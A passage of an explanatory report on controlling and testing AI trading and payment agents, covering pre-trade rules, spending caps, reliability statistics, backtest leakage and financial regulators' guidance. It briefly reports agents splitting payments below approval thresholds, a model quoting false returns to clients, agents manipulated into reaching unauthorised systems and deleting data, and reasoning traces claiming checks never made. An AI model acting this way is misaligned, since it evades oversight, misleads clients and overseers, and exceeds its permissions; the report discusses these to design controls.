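The SEC's Rule 15c3-5, adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires American brokers to run pre-trade controls. Knight broke this rule. The European Commission's equivalent for firms that trade with algorithms is *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6. The table compares RTS 6 with the American rule as printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

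| Matter | Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and size | Reject orders outside appropriate limits, singly or over a short period | Price collars, and caps on order value, order volume and number of messages |
| Exposure | Credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker as a whole | Market and credit risk limits based on the firm's capital, strategy and experience |
| Repetition | Reject orders that appear to be duplicates | Disable a strategy after a set number of repeated executions until a designated person re-enables it |
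| Emergency stop | No separate requirement | Be able to cancel any or all unexecuted orders immediately |
| Monitoring | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Real-time alerts within five seconds |
| Responsibility | The chief executive certifies the controls every year | The trader and an independent risk function both monitor trading |

Both rules apply regardless of what produces the order, though neither mentions language models. The American rule requires the financial controls to be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so a customer's agent can't raise its own limit.

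European firms can override a block on an order, but only temporarily, for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the override, and a designated person must authorise it. Trading venues must also run their own price collars and caps on order size, according to the FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls*, so an exchange can still reject an order that a broker's faulty check let through.

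Rule 15c3-5 requires financial controls that limit the broker's exposure, which leaves a gap in protection for retail customers. If a customer has $100,000 in cash and her agent puts all of it into one small company, the broker has lent nothing and may have no reason to reject the order. Robinhood and Interactive Brokers partly fill this gap by confining agents to money that the customer has set aside. This limits how much an agent can lose, but not how quickly it can lose it or what it can buy.

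The European kill switch cancels only orders that haven't been filled, so RTS 6 also requires a plan for managing outstanding orders and positions, and for shutting an algorithm down without disrupting the market.

### When the check reads the wrong data

An exposure check with a $10,000 limit would have stopped the agent that bought $8,000 of the same stock every day. On the second day, the check would have added the $8,000 order to the $8,000 already held and rejected the purchase. But if the check had read the same broken file as the agent, it would have found no holdings and approved all twelve purchases.

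The check should therefore have its own source of data. RTS 6 requires firms to reconcile their own trading logs with records from trading venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time where those parties supply the information that fast. A robot can similarly compare readings from a camera and a laser scanner. If the two sources disagree, or one stops updating, the check should use the worse case, such as the larger holding or the shorter distance.

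Two sources help only if they fail for different reasons. A shrink-wrapped pallet may confuse both a camera and a laser scanner, and a broker's records can be wrong too. Reconciliation also takes time. If an agent sends 20 orders a second and the broker's records arrive two seconds late, those records could be missing 40 orders. To deal with this, the European Commission requires firms to include every order in their pre-trade calculations as soon as they send it.

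### Harms without a rule

In Ling and colleagues' simulation, a position limit would have blocked every excessive trade that GPT-5.4 attempted, whatever the model's reasons, but it would not have stopped the model from quoting false returns to clients. An order doesn't record whether what the model told the client was true.

One fix is to list what an agent may do instead of what it may not. A payment agent that can pay only approved suppliers doesn't need a rule for every kind of fraudster. SafeGate similarly defers a hazard for which it has no template, and people can then add one. But its language model has to detect the hazard first. If the model misses it and no template covers it, SafeGate will authorise the command.

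Lists of permitted actions also work better for narrow tasks, such as paying a firm's suppliers, than for work in a kitchen, where nobody can list every safe arrangement of objects. For general-purpose robots, the best available option may be to limit the harm from unforeseen mistakes, for instance with low speeds, weak motors and no access to chemicals.

### Forty payments of €990

Suppose a firm requires a person to approve any payment of €1,000 or more. An agent could still send €39,600 to one recipient without approval by making 40 payments of €990, each of which complies with the rule.

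An agent with a target for paying invoices quickly might split a payment into amounts below the approval threshold because approval takes a day, even if it isn't malicious. A fraudster who knows the threshold could also send the agent 40 small invoices.

A limit on the running total solves the simplest version of this problem. With a cap of €3,000 per recipient per day, the fourth payment would bring the total to €3,960, so the software would hold it for approval. If the agent instead pays 40 different recipients, the firm needs a cap across all of them, and if it pays one recipient a week, the firm needs a monthly or yearly cap. The cap also has to cover all the firm's agents together. Two agents that check a shared budget at the same moment can both spend the last €1,000, so the software should reserve the money before it approves the payment.

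Caps don't detect fraud, so an agent that stays just below a daily cap of €3,000 can still lose nearly €3,000 a day until someone notices. The firm should therefore base the cap on how much it could afford to lose before its next proper review of the accounts.

Robots' actions can add up in the same way. A robot that puts each box in a permitted place may eventually block a fire exit. In ten of SafeGate's simulated scenarios, the action itself was harmless but its result was dangerous. RoboGuard's prewritten rules allowed all ten, while SafeGate, which also checks the resulting state, stopped them. However, all 30 scenarios in that simulation were hazardous, so a system that refused everything would have scored just as well.

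### When filters block useful work

A robot can look safe because it never gets far enough into a task to cause harm, whether because a filter blocks too many of its actions or because it is clumsy. *MANIGUARD* (2026), a set of safety tests for robot arms, found that for policies not trained on the task, between half and four-fifths of the apparent safety came from runs in which the robot never engaged with the relevant object. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that costs can also fall because a run ended before the robot reached its goal.

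Blocking too much can also make a system less safe. If a price collar rejects dozens of good orders on every volatile day, traders will ask for a wider one, and staff who handle many overrides may start approving them without checking. The European rule allows overrides only in exceptional cases, which works only if most blocked orders are bad.

It is often more useful for a filter to reduce an action than to block it. The barrier function slows the robot instead of stopping it, and an exposure check could cut a $2,000 order to the $1,500 that fits under the limit. Reducing an order isn't always right, since half of a hedge may protect the customer less than they expect, so the agent has to find out what actually went through.

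A robot can also back up and try again. *SafeLoop* (2026) describes a wrapper that returns a robot arm to an earlier position when it detects risk. In simulation, it reduced the rate of body-level hazards from 22.9% to 5.7% for one VLA, with task success almost unchanged. Compared with a method that only stopped the robot, SafeLoop completed slightly more tasks (59.6% against 56.3%) and had fewer hazards involving objects (6.8% against 10.7%), but slightly more body-level hazards (5.2% against 4.7%). Backing up is itself a movement, so it can carry risk, and the approach is less suited to payments that have already left an account.

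## How much testing is enough

Limits outside the model can cap the damage from a bad order, but a firm also needs to know how often its agent proposes one. It can find out by running the agent many times and counting the errors. How many runs the firm needs depends on how rare the errors must be and how closely the test resembles the agent's real work.

### The 3N rule

Suppose an agent gets a proportion p of its orders wrong, and its errors are independent. The chance that it completes n orders without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. A firm that wants to claim fewer than one error in N orders should choose n so that an agent exactly at that limit has at most a 5% chance of passing:

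(1 − 1/N)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For large N, the left side is close to e^(−n/N), so n must be at least N × ln 20, or about 3N. The firm therefore needs about 30,000 orders without an error to claim with 95% confidence that fewer than one order in 10,000 is wrong.

The 95% is how often the test would fail an agent whose error rate is exactly at the limit. Agents that are better than the firm requires can also fail. An agent that errs once in 20,000 orders has half the error rate the firm allows, but only a 22% chance of passing (e^(−1.5)). An agent with a tenth of the allowed error rate would pass 74% of the time.

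A firm that wants to tolerate one error has to plan a longer test of about 47,000 orders, or 63,000 for two errors.

Someone also has to check the orders for errors, which takes 1,500 hours for 30,000 orders at three minutes each. If the checkers miss 30% of the errors, finding none in 30,000 orders supports only a claim that the error rate is below one in 7,000. Software can easily check whether an order exceeded a limit, but not whether it was what the client meant.

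### Failures too rare to test for

Kalra and Paddock, of RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles, or one per 92 million. Showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take about 275 million miles of driving without a death, three times that distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. Two thousand cars could do it in under eight months, but running that many would be closer to deploying the cars than testing them.

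Aircraft have to meet a much stricter standard. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts the acceptable rate of catastrophic failure at about one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini showed in 1993 why testing can't establish such a rate. If a system is known only to have run for n hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another n hours without failing is about 50%. Even a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure would therefore take a billion hours of testing to establish, or around 115,000 years.

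Regulators certify aircraft anyway because engineers also examine the design and can explain why it should contain few faults. Bloomfield and Rushby think this kind of understanding is infeasible for current machine learning, whose inner workings are opaque. They recommend guarding machine-learning components with simpler ones, as in the Simplex pattern.

An error rate of one order in 10,000 is comparatively easy to test, but finance has rare failures too. Suppose a broker wants to claim that a ruinous day like Knight's will happen less than once in 20 years. The trials are now days instead of orders, so by the 3N rule the broker would need 60 years without such a day.

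### Thirty thousand orders in a calm market

The 3N rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose an agent makes an error once in 100,000 orders on calm days but once in 100 on crash days, and one day in 50 is a crash day. Its overall error rate is 0.98 × 0.00001 + 0.02 × 0.01, or about one in 4,800, which is about twice the permitted rate of one in 10,000. A test of 30,000 orders would probably miss this if they all came from calm days.

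| Source of the 30,000 orders | Chance that the agent passes |
|---|---|
| Calm days only | 74% |
| Ten random days, 3,000 orders each | About 60% |
| A separate random day for each order | 0.2% |

Testing on ten random days is hardly better than testing on calm days, because there is an 82% chance that none of the ten is a crash day. The firm's 30,000 orders sample only ten days of market conditions. A test of 300 orders from crash days would have a 95% chance of revealing the agent's flaw.

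Bloomfield and Rushby say that tests must be a random sample of the conditions the system will meet, in an environment that reproduces the real one. Using the system haphazardly for a while doesn't meet this requirement.

Salako and Zhao (2022) found in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that when tests may be correlated, a run with no failures justifies less confidence in some scenarios than a run with a few. One possible reason is that the absence of failures can indicate that every test exercised the same easy behaviour.

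### What survives a change

Evidence from one environment may be only partly relevant to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven safely in winter and now has to drive in summer. It uses conservative Bayesian inference, which combines test results with an assessor's prior beliefs. The assessor needs to state only the few beliefs she can defend, and the method calculates the lowest confidence consistent with them.

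In one example, an assessor starts out 80% confident that a car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 driving scenarios in each season, and 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter. She wants to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure and no winter testing, she is 84.4% confident of this. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises her confidence to about 89.9%. Those 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving adds less and less confidence.

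This is more sensible than reusing all the old evidence or throwing it all away. But it works only when there is good reason to think the new environment is no worse than the old one, so it wouldn't help a trading agent moving from a calm market into a crisis.

The method also assumes the car's software stays the same, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and requires the tests behind a reliability claim to use the same version of the software. For an AI agent, a new model, an edited prompt or an extra tool can each count as a new version. An agent that places 500 orders a day and gets a new model every 20 trading days completes only 10,000 orders per version, so no version reaches 30,000.

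*Regression tests*, which rerun old cases on a new version, can recover some of the lost evidence. Suppose people have already checked 30,000 of the agent's orders. If the new version produces the same order for 29,500 of them, people need to check only the other 500, which takes 25 hours instead of 1,500. This works only if the developers did not tune the new version on those cases. A single rerun may not be enough, because identical calls to a language model can give different outputs even at its least random setting, as *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) points out.

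Regression tests are less useful for long tasks. Once a new version of the agent acts differently at step 3, it faces a different situation at step 4, and the old expected answers no longer apply.

Prior confidence can reduce the amount of testing much further. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, if assessors are 95% confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure make another 10n failure-free hours likely. Most of that confidence comes from the prior, however. An assessor who is 95% sure that there are no faults is already at least 95% sure that there will be no failures, and the test raises this to only about 96% for the next 10n hours. Nobody has good grounds for such a prior about a large neural network, though engineers might have them for a simple component that checks the network's actions.

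### The best of many backtests

A *backtest* runs a trading strategy on past market data. It is quick and risks no money, so developers can run hundreds and report only the best result.

Traders often judge strategies by the *Sharpe ratio*, the average return above that of a risk-free investment divided by how much returns fluctuate. Over five years of data, a worthless strategy will have a measured annual Sharpe ratio of about 0, give or take 0.45 (1/√5). The best of 100 independent worthless strategies will have a measured ratio of about 1.1 on average, which many investors would consider good.

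In *What survives honest evaluation?*, Gencay (2026) asked an agent based on GPT-4.1 to design 100 strategies for large American stocks using data from 2017 to 2021. The best had a Sharpe ratio of 1.69, compared with 1.15 for buying and holding the stocks. On data from 2022 to 2025, which the agent hadn't seen during its search, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18. The strategy earned 4.7% over those four years, while buying and holding earned 40.8%.

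A statistical correction, the *deflated Sharpe ratio*, had already given reason to doubt the strategy. It tests a result against a threshold that rises with the number of strategies tried and how widely their results vary. After 102 recorded trials, the threshold was 1.21. The strategy's Sharpe ratio exceeded it, but with only 86% confidence, short of the usual 95%. The correction works only if every trial is counted, so Gencay's software recorded each strategy the agent tested.

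More data would help, but it accumulates slowly in markets. A strategy with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs about eleven years of new data to be distinguishable from luck, because its expected t-statistic grows with the square root of time and takes (2/0.6)² ≈ 11 years to reach 2.

The same selection problem affects safety tests. Suppose a developer tries 20 prompts, and with each one the agent's true error rate is exactly at the limit of one in 10,000 orders. The chance that at least one prompt passes the 30,000-order test is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the developer should retest the selected prompt on new cases before claiming anything about it.

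### Tests the model has already seen

Gencay also planted a strategy that used the next day's returns. Its Sharpe ratio was 34.7 in the first period and 51.5 in the second, and it passed the statistical correction easily. Corrections for luck don't detect *leakage*, in which a strategy uses information that wasn't available at the time.

A language model may have read about a market crash during training, so it can "predict" the crash in a backtest even if every input is correctly dated. Ordinary software has this problem only if someone feeds it data from after the simulated date.

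*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng et al., 2025) compared five published trading agents before and after their model's training cutoff. All five used GPT-4o, whose training data ended in October 2023. The market rose by about 13–14% in both half-year test periods, one in 2021 and the other in late 2024, but the agents' returns were 50–72% lower in the later period. The periods can differ in many ways besides whether the model had already seen data from them, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive. But GPT-4o and two other models also answered more than 85% of questions about past prices and market events correctly from memory.

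Hiding names and dates is one remedy. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, replaced the names of Chinese stocks with codes and calendar dates with day numbers. In one check, a model that had recommended a stock as a "defensive blue-chip" made no trades in any of 25 runs once the names were hidden. The test supplied only prices, volumes and figures calculated from them, so the model had been relying on its memory of the company.

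Ten recent models then traded masked stocks from January 2024 to April 2026. Five beat the index's 37% gain, and the best earned 85%. But when Zhu and colleagues separated out returns from the general market and from common styles such as buying recent winners, nine of the ten had lost money through their choice of individual stocks, and the other, Claude Opus 4.7, had gained 0.2%. The models' returns came mostly from taking risks that paid off in that period but might not in the next.

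Leakage doesn't always inflate returns by much. Masking changed the reasoning of the model that Zhu and colleagues studied most closely, but hardly changed its results (−2.1% unmasked, −1.8% masked). *TradingMoE* (2026) tested a trading method with a model released in March 2026 on stock prices from April to June, which the model couldn't have memorised. The method still beat the rivals its developers chose. They were testing their own work over only three months, but using a model older than the test data is a sound approach. Its drawback is that testers have to wait for new data after each new model is released.

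### Twenty years instead of six months

Many published agents look good partly because their tests were short. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* that TradingAgents was tested on three stocks over three months. They retested two other agents, FinMem and FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They chose stocks by fixed rules from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that had since been delisted. Leaving those companies out would have made every strategy look better than it was.

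| Result | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual return, randomly chosen stocks | 6.7% | 4.5% | −0.1% |
| Sharpe ratio in years when the market rose at least 20% | 0.61 | 0.12 | −0.19 |
| Sharpe ratio in years when it fell at least 20% | −0.28 | −0.38 | −0.97 |

FinAgent earned more than buying and holding when the stocks were recent winners (14.0% a year against 9.9%), but its Sharpe ratio was much lower. Neither agent showed statistically significant skill. Leakage can't explain their poor results, because it would have improved them.

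The agents were too cautious in good years and too aggressive in bad ones. A six-month test in a calm market would miss the second fault, which matters more for safety. However, 2008 is probably the only year in the period when the market fell by 20%, so the last row of the table is based on little data. The agents also used GPT-4o and similar models, which are now old.

### Prices that don't react

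Even a long backtest without leakage replays prices that the agent can't change. If an agent sells $1 million of a stock that trades $10 million a day, its sales will probably push the price down. A backtest can subtract an estimated cost for this, as Gencay's did, but the next day's recorded price will still be unaffected by the agent's sales. A backtest therefore can't show how an agent would react to a price fall that it caused.

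Recorded drives have the same limitation. If a simulated car brakes earlier than the original car did, the recorded vehicle behind won't slow down and may drive straight through it.

### Four further sources of evidence

A simulated market can respond to an agent's orders, as Wang and Saxena's did, and a developer can run a thousand simulated crashes overnight. But 30 million orders without a failure in a simulator are evidence only of how the agent behaves in that simulator. Models may also recognise a simulation. *Machine Spirits* (2026) put language models into a market experiment first published in 2008, and most of the leading models tested showed some prior knowledge of the experiment. Gemini 3 Flash used that knowledge to exploit weaker agents, although prior knowledge didn't seem to drive the models' core behaviour.

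**Scenario tests** put the agent in deliberately difficult situations, such as a market crash, a false headline or a child stepping into a robot's path. They find faults efficiently, as the 300 crash-day orders showed. But they don't give an overall error rate unless testers know how often each situation occurs, and they leave out situations nobody thought of.

In **shadow operation**, the agent receives live data and makes decisions, but none of them are executed. The conditions are real, the data is too new for the model to have memorised, and nobody can lose money. The main weakness of this test is that the agent never has to deal with the results of its own actions.

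The agent that bought $8,000 of the same stock every day illustrates this weakness. Its faulty record always showed zero shares. In shadow operation, the client's real account would also hold zero shares, because none of the purchases would go through. Proposing the same purchase every day would then be correct, and the bug would be invisible. A simulated account that records the agent's imaginary trades could reveal the bug, but the developer would have to assume a price for each order.

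**Staged release.** A firm can give the agent real authority over small amounts and expand it as evidence accumulates. This is the only one of the four methods that tests real consequences. If 100 accounts each place ten orders a day, the agent will have placed 30,000 orders after 30 trading days, although the market may be calm throughout. Even if none of those orders has an error, the agent's error rate could still be as high as one in 10,000, so the firm should expect up to 30 errors in the next 300,000 orders. If each order is capped at $500 and can't lose more than its value, those errors would cost at most $15,000.

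Small stages can't reveal problems that appear only at scale. A $500 order doesn't move the price of a large stock, and 100 agents may be too few to cause a market crash together.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a possible staged release for a system that ultimately needs assurance for a billion hours. A small fleet might run for only 100,000 hours in its first year. With strong prior confidence, 10,000 hours of testing could justify that first year, and experience from it would then help justify the second. Koopman objects to this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulating experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that early users bear more risk, but consider this ethical if the risk is tolerable from the start. That defence relies on strong prior confidence, which AI agents lack, so the early stages of their release need tight external limits.

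*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues against extrapolating from a falling number of human interventions to support safety claims for driverless cars. The software usually changes during testing, and drivers may intervene less because they have come to trust it.

### Why advice is easier to test

A bank can test an advisory system that flags suspicious payments by running it on 30,000 old payments whose outcomes are known. The system's answer on one payment doesn't change the next payment in the log, so its accuracy on the log is a good guide to its accuracy in use. A study with the bank's analysts can then measure how often they follow bad advice.

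The bank still has to use recent and varied payments, repeat the test when the model changes, and check for leakage. Tests on logged cases can also give misleading results if people follow the advice closely enough to change later cases. For example, if the bank blocks every payment the system flags, fraudsters will adapt, and last year's log will no longer resemble this year's payments.

For a system that acts, recorded data shows only situations that someone else's actions led to. A warehouse could check a route planner on 10,000 recorded requests and learn most of what it needs to know about the advice. Recordings of human drivers would reveal much less about software that drives the truck itself, because the software's errors can lead to situations the drivers never met, as happens in imitation learning.

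## Validation and accountability in finance

Banks had to decide how far to trust a computer's answers long before AI agents existed. A bank that lends based on a default forecast loses money if the forecast is wrong, so banks list the models they rely on, test them and limit their use. This practice is called *model risk management*. American regulators set out their version in a 2011 letter known as SR 11-7. They replaced it in April 2026 and left AI agents out of the new version.

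### Validating a model that informs a decision

Suppose a model estimates the chance that a borrower will default, and a loan officer uses the estimate to decide on the loan. The table applies the main practices in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) to this model.

| Practice | What the bank does | Example for the loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Keeps a record of its models and their risks | Notes who owns the model and that it covers only car loans |
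| Conceptual soundness | Examines the design, assumptions and data | Asks whether data from a boom can predict defaults in a recession |
| Outcomes analysis | Compares the model's output with what happened | Counts the defaults |
| Effective challenge | Has independent experts criticise the model, with enough standing to force changes | A team that didn't build the model can delay its launch |
| Ongoing monitoring | Checks whether the model still works as clients and markets change | Repeats the tests when the bank starts lending to students |

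Outcomes analysis is the simplest of these. If the model predicts a 2% default rate on 10,000 loans, the bank expects 200 defaults. If defaults are independent, chance will rarely move the count by more than about 28, or two standard deviations (2 × √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98)). A count of 260 suggests that the model is too optimistic, or that a recession has hit many borrowers at once.

This works because the model only produces a number. The bank can store that number, wait for the loan to mature and compare it with the loan's outcome.

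### What replaced SR 11-7

The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued the new guidance on April 17, 2026. It also replaced separate documents on money-laundering models and credit scoring, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The regulators expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they won't criticise a bank just for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

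A footnote puts generative and agentic AI outside the scope of the guidance because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management to choose suitable controls. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objected that this leaves bankers to work out for themselves how to manage agents.

Some agents might have fallen outside the guidance even without the footnote. The regulators define a model as a complex method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", whereas a payment agent makes payments. The definition also excludes software that follows fixed rules, such as a spending cap. A bank could therefore limit a payment agent with a spending cap without the guidance covering either the agent or the cap.

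The exclusion is defensible, since applying a checklist written for forecasts to an agent might produce a lot of paperwork and little safety. But it leaves a gap in the guidance, and banks are already deploying agents. The regulators planned to request information on AI models, including agentic ones, according to KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026). The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that British regulators, by contrast, consider that their existing rules, including a 2023 statement on model risk (SS1/23), already apply to AI.

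### Validating a payment agent

Suppose a bank uses an agent to pay its own suppliers. The agent reads each invoice, matches it to a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank details and sends the money. The bank's validators can still apply the practices in the table, but they need different tests.

An agent's task often has no single correct result for a validator to check against. If a supplier bills $12,000 but has delivered only $9,000 worth of goods, the agent might reasonably pay $9,000, hold the invoice or write to the supplier, but it shouldn't pay $12,000. The validator has to define the acceptable and forbidden results, then check the ledger after each run. She also has to repeat each case, because the agent may act differently the next time. By the rule of three, she needs about 60 runs without an overpayment to claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent overpays this invoice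 in fewer than one run out of 20. She should also look for invoices the agent never paid, since a missing payment leaves no transaction to inspect.

**Tools and permissions** can change an agent's behaviour even if the model stays the same. *The Future of Agentic AI*, a joint paper by British regulators in the DRCF, describes an agentic system as the agents, the outside systems they act on and, where appropriate, an interface for people. An inventory entry that gives only the model's name would leave out most of that system. If staff can switch 12 tools on or off independently, the agent has 4,096 possible configurations (2¹²). The bank cannot validate them all, so it should approve one or a few and have software block the rest.

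The validator then has to try to make the agent exceed its permissions. *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (Turner, 2026) reports that when a large life insurer tested its agents this way, people could manipulate them into trying to access unauthorised systems, and one agent tried to delete data files. The validator should record such attempts even when an external control stops them, because they show what the agent might do if someone later loosened the control.

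Low-risk components can also combine into a high-risk action, as Ramasamy S pointed out in an individual response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation. For example, one agent might update supplier records and another might pay any supplier on record. Neither can steal money alone, but a fraudster who fools the first agent can get paid by the second. Banks have long given these two jobs to different people, and a validator should test whether the agents undo that separation.

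An outside supplier can change the model before the bank has finished testing it. If validation takes six weeks and the supplier updates the model every four, the bank will always be approving an old version. Under the new American guidance, banks should still validate and monitor the models they buy, even though suppliers may withhold code, data and methods. For an agent, the bank could require the supplier to keep the approved version available until the bank has tested the next one, though this may delay security fixes. The validator should also test the bank's controls by deliberately substituting a different version. The controls should detect the change and limit the agent to drafting payments until someone has rerun the tests.

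Finally, the validator has to test how the agent reached its result. Suppose the agent copies bank details from the email that came with an invoice instead of using the bank's verified supplier register. As long as the emails contain the correct details, every payment will be correct and outcomes analysis won't reveal the fault. The validator can test for it by changing the account number in the email and leaving the register unchanged. If the money goes to the new account, the agent fails the test.

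Reading the agent's own explanation is a weaker test. Devin warned in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* that people may mistake a reasoning trace for proof of how an agent reached a decision. An agent can write that it checked the register without opening it. The validator should compare the explanation with a log of tool calls that the agent can't edit.

### The Financial Stability Board's practices

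The Financial Stability Board's final guidance of October 15, 2026 covers the agents that the American guidance leaves out. Four of its 12 practices apply to the whole organisation and deal with strategy, accountability, AI risk management and adapting to new technology. The other eight apply to each use of AI and deal with risk assessment, choice of technology, data, explainability, performance, human oversight, cyber security and outside suppliers.

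All 12 practices are voluntary, and firms can adapt them to their size and risks. In *The FSB’s Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), which discussed the June draft, Skadden still expected them to influence supervision because they bring together what major financial regulators already expect.

Accountability for agents depends largely on being able to identify each one. If three agents share a login, the log may show that one of them sent $40,000 to a fraudster, but not which one or on whose instructions. JPMorgan Chase, in its response to the draft, suggested that firms could give agents individual identifiers and, for some uses, record who invoked, approved, configured or supervised them. Stephen T, another respondent, also wanted every agent to have an accountable owner. With an owner assigned, the bank can find the person who should have revoked an agent's access when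 its project ended.

The June draft also proposed limits on what agents may do, with human approval for high-risk actions such as transactions above a certain size, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. The final version calls for risk-based approval triggers. It bases the level of oversight on the importance and risk of each use, and on how autonomous, complex and explainable the AI is, according to InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026).

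This is an improvement because size is a poor measure of risk. A $50,000 payment to a landlord of ten years may be safer than an $800 payment to an account that first appeared this morning. The bank in the example could require approval for any new recipient, any change to a supplier's bank details, and any payment that takes the day's total above a limit. It could also forbid some actions, such as editing the supplier register or changing the agent's own permissions, but these prohibitions need to be enforced outside the model.

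The draft's idea of treating agents as "synthetic employees" had some practical value, because a firm can give an agent a personal login, limited access and a manager, as it would a new employee. JPMorgan Chase accepted that some controls might resemble those for employees, but urged firms to focus on what they need for attribution, accountability and oversight.

The final guidance replaced the employee comparison with a warning that agents don't reason like humans. A manager who thought of agents as staff might trust them for reasons that apply only to people. An employee who passes a test on fraud will usually remember the material a month later, but an agent that passes may fail after someone gives it a new tool or edits one line of its prompt. Employees also fear dismissal, and each makes their own mistakes, while a thousand copies of an agent can all make the same one.

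### Which rules are binding

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has added guidance but no new rules for AI. In October 2026 it published examples of good and poor practice. Some firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them, so staff had no clear way to raise problems, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026).

The FCA addressed agents more directly on November 24. It expects firms to understand how autonomous their systems are and to show that they can manage the risks in real time and under stress, Infosecurity Magazine reported. Firms should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent. If a firm breaches existing requirements, the FCA can fine it, censure it publicly, ban individuals from regulated work or prosecute.

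In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokers, warned in its 2026 annual oversight report that AI agents may act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them. It also warned that long chains of reasoning can make agents' results hard to trace. The report creates no new duties, but FINRA's existing rules require brokers to supervise their business.

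| Document | Binding? | Coverage of agents |
|---|---|---|
| American model risk guidance, April 2026 | No | Leaves them out |
| Financial Stability Board's practices, October 2026 | No | Covers them directly |
| FCA guidance, November 2026 | Not in itself, but the duties it explains are | Applies existing duties to them |
| FINRA's 2026 oversight report | Not in itself, but FINRA's supervision rules are | Warns about them |
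| American and European rules on pre-trade controls | Yes | Apply to orders whatever produces them |

Only the last row requires specific technical limits, and those rules cover trading, not payments to suppliers.

### Who answers for a transaction

When an agent makes an unauthorised or mistaken transaction, a regulator may hold one party responsible while another bears the loss.

The firm answers to the regulator. The FCA says this applies even when the firm uses another company's agent, so a British bank can't defend itself by blaming its AI supplier. The bank may be able to recover money from the supplier, depending on their contract. Insurance may not cover the remaining losses. American Banker cites a report by Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that standard policies leave significant gaps in coverage, even though American lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021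 and 2025. The percentage is less informative than the gaps, because generative AI was barely on the market in 2021.

Senior managers in Britain also answer personally for the parts of a firm they run. The FCA's chief data officer, Jessica Rusu, told Reuters that the risks of agents come mainly from how fast they can act, and that the FCA would use existing rules to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing (The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025)). Managers have to take "reasonable steps" to understand and control the risks. In a speech quoted by Aveni, a software vendor, Sheldon Mills, who led an FCA review of AI in retail finance, asked what reasonable steps would look like when a model updates weekly. The November guidance mentions effective oversight, suitable controls and routes for escalating problems, but what counts as reasonable is still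 open to dispute. A manager would have a much better defence if she could show that the model was retested after every update and that she had seen the results.

Customers may bear the loss when they use their own agent. Suppose a woman in the United States tells her shopping agent to spend up to $200 on shoes.

- If it buys a $180 pair in the wrong colour, she authorised the payment and has to rely on the shop's returns policy.
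- If a thief steals the agent's access token and empties her account, the payments are probably unauthorised, and federal law limits her loss if she reports them promptly.
- If the agent itself spends $900, the answer is less clear.

The official commentary on Regulation E, the American rule on electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, covers a similar case involving people. If a consumer gives someone, such as a family member or co-worker, access to her account and that person exceeds the authority she gave them, she is fully liable until she tells the bank to stop accepting their transfers. If courts treat an AI agent the same way, she will pay the whole $900, even though she set a lower limit.

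With a signed payment mandate, the bank could see the $200 limit and reject the payment. Without one, the bank may be unable to tell whether the customer wanted the payment or her agent made a mistake. American Banker's *AI agents are going to test the limits of bank compliance* warned that agents make the two harder to tell apart, and that their constant transfers can cause errors in fraud detection systems designed around human habits.

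### Technology-neutral or bespoke rules

Many financial firms would rather apply existing rules to agents than get new ones. UK Finance (2025), a trade association, argued that agentic AI doesn't need different treatment in principle, though it acknowledged particular risks from agents' autonomy and opacity. The FCA's review came to a similar conclusion. Participating firms wanted the existing rules clarified rather than replaced, according to Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* (2026).

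The case for technology-neutral rules is strongest where they concern results. A customer who loses $10,000 to an excessive order is no better off if a spreadsheet sent it instead of an AI agent, and a firm can't escape a general order limit by claiming that its software isn't AI. Neutral rules also last longer. A rule written for chatbots in 2023 might have required a warning label on every answer but not covered payments. International firms have a further reason to resist national AI rulebooks, because they want rules to be consistent across countries. GFMA (2026), which represents global financial firms, praised the Financial Stability Board for promoting such consistency.

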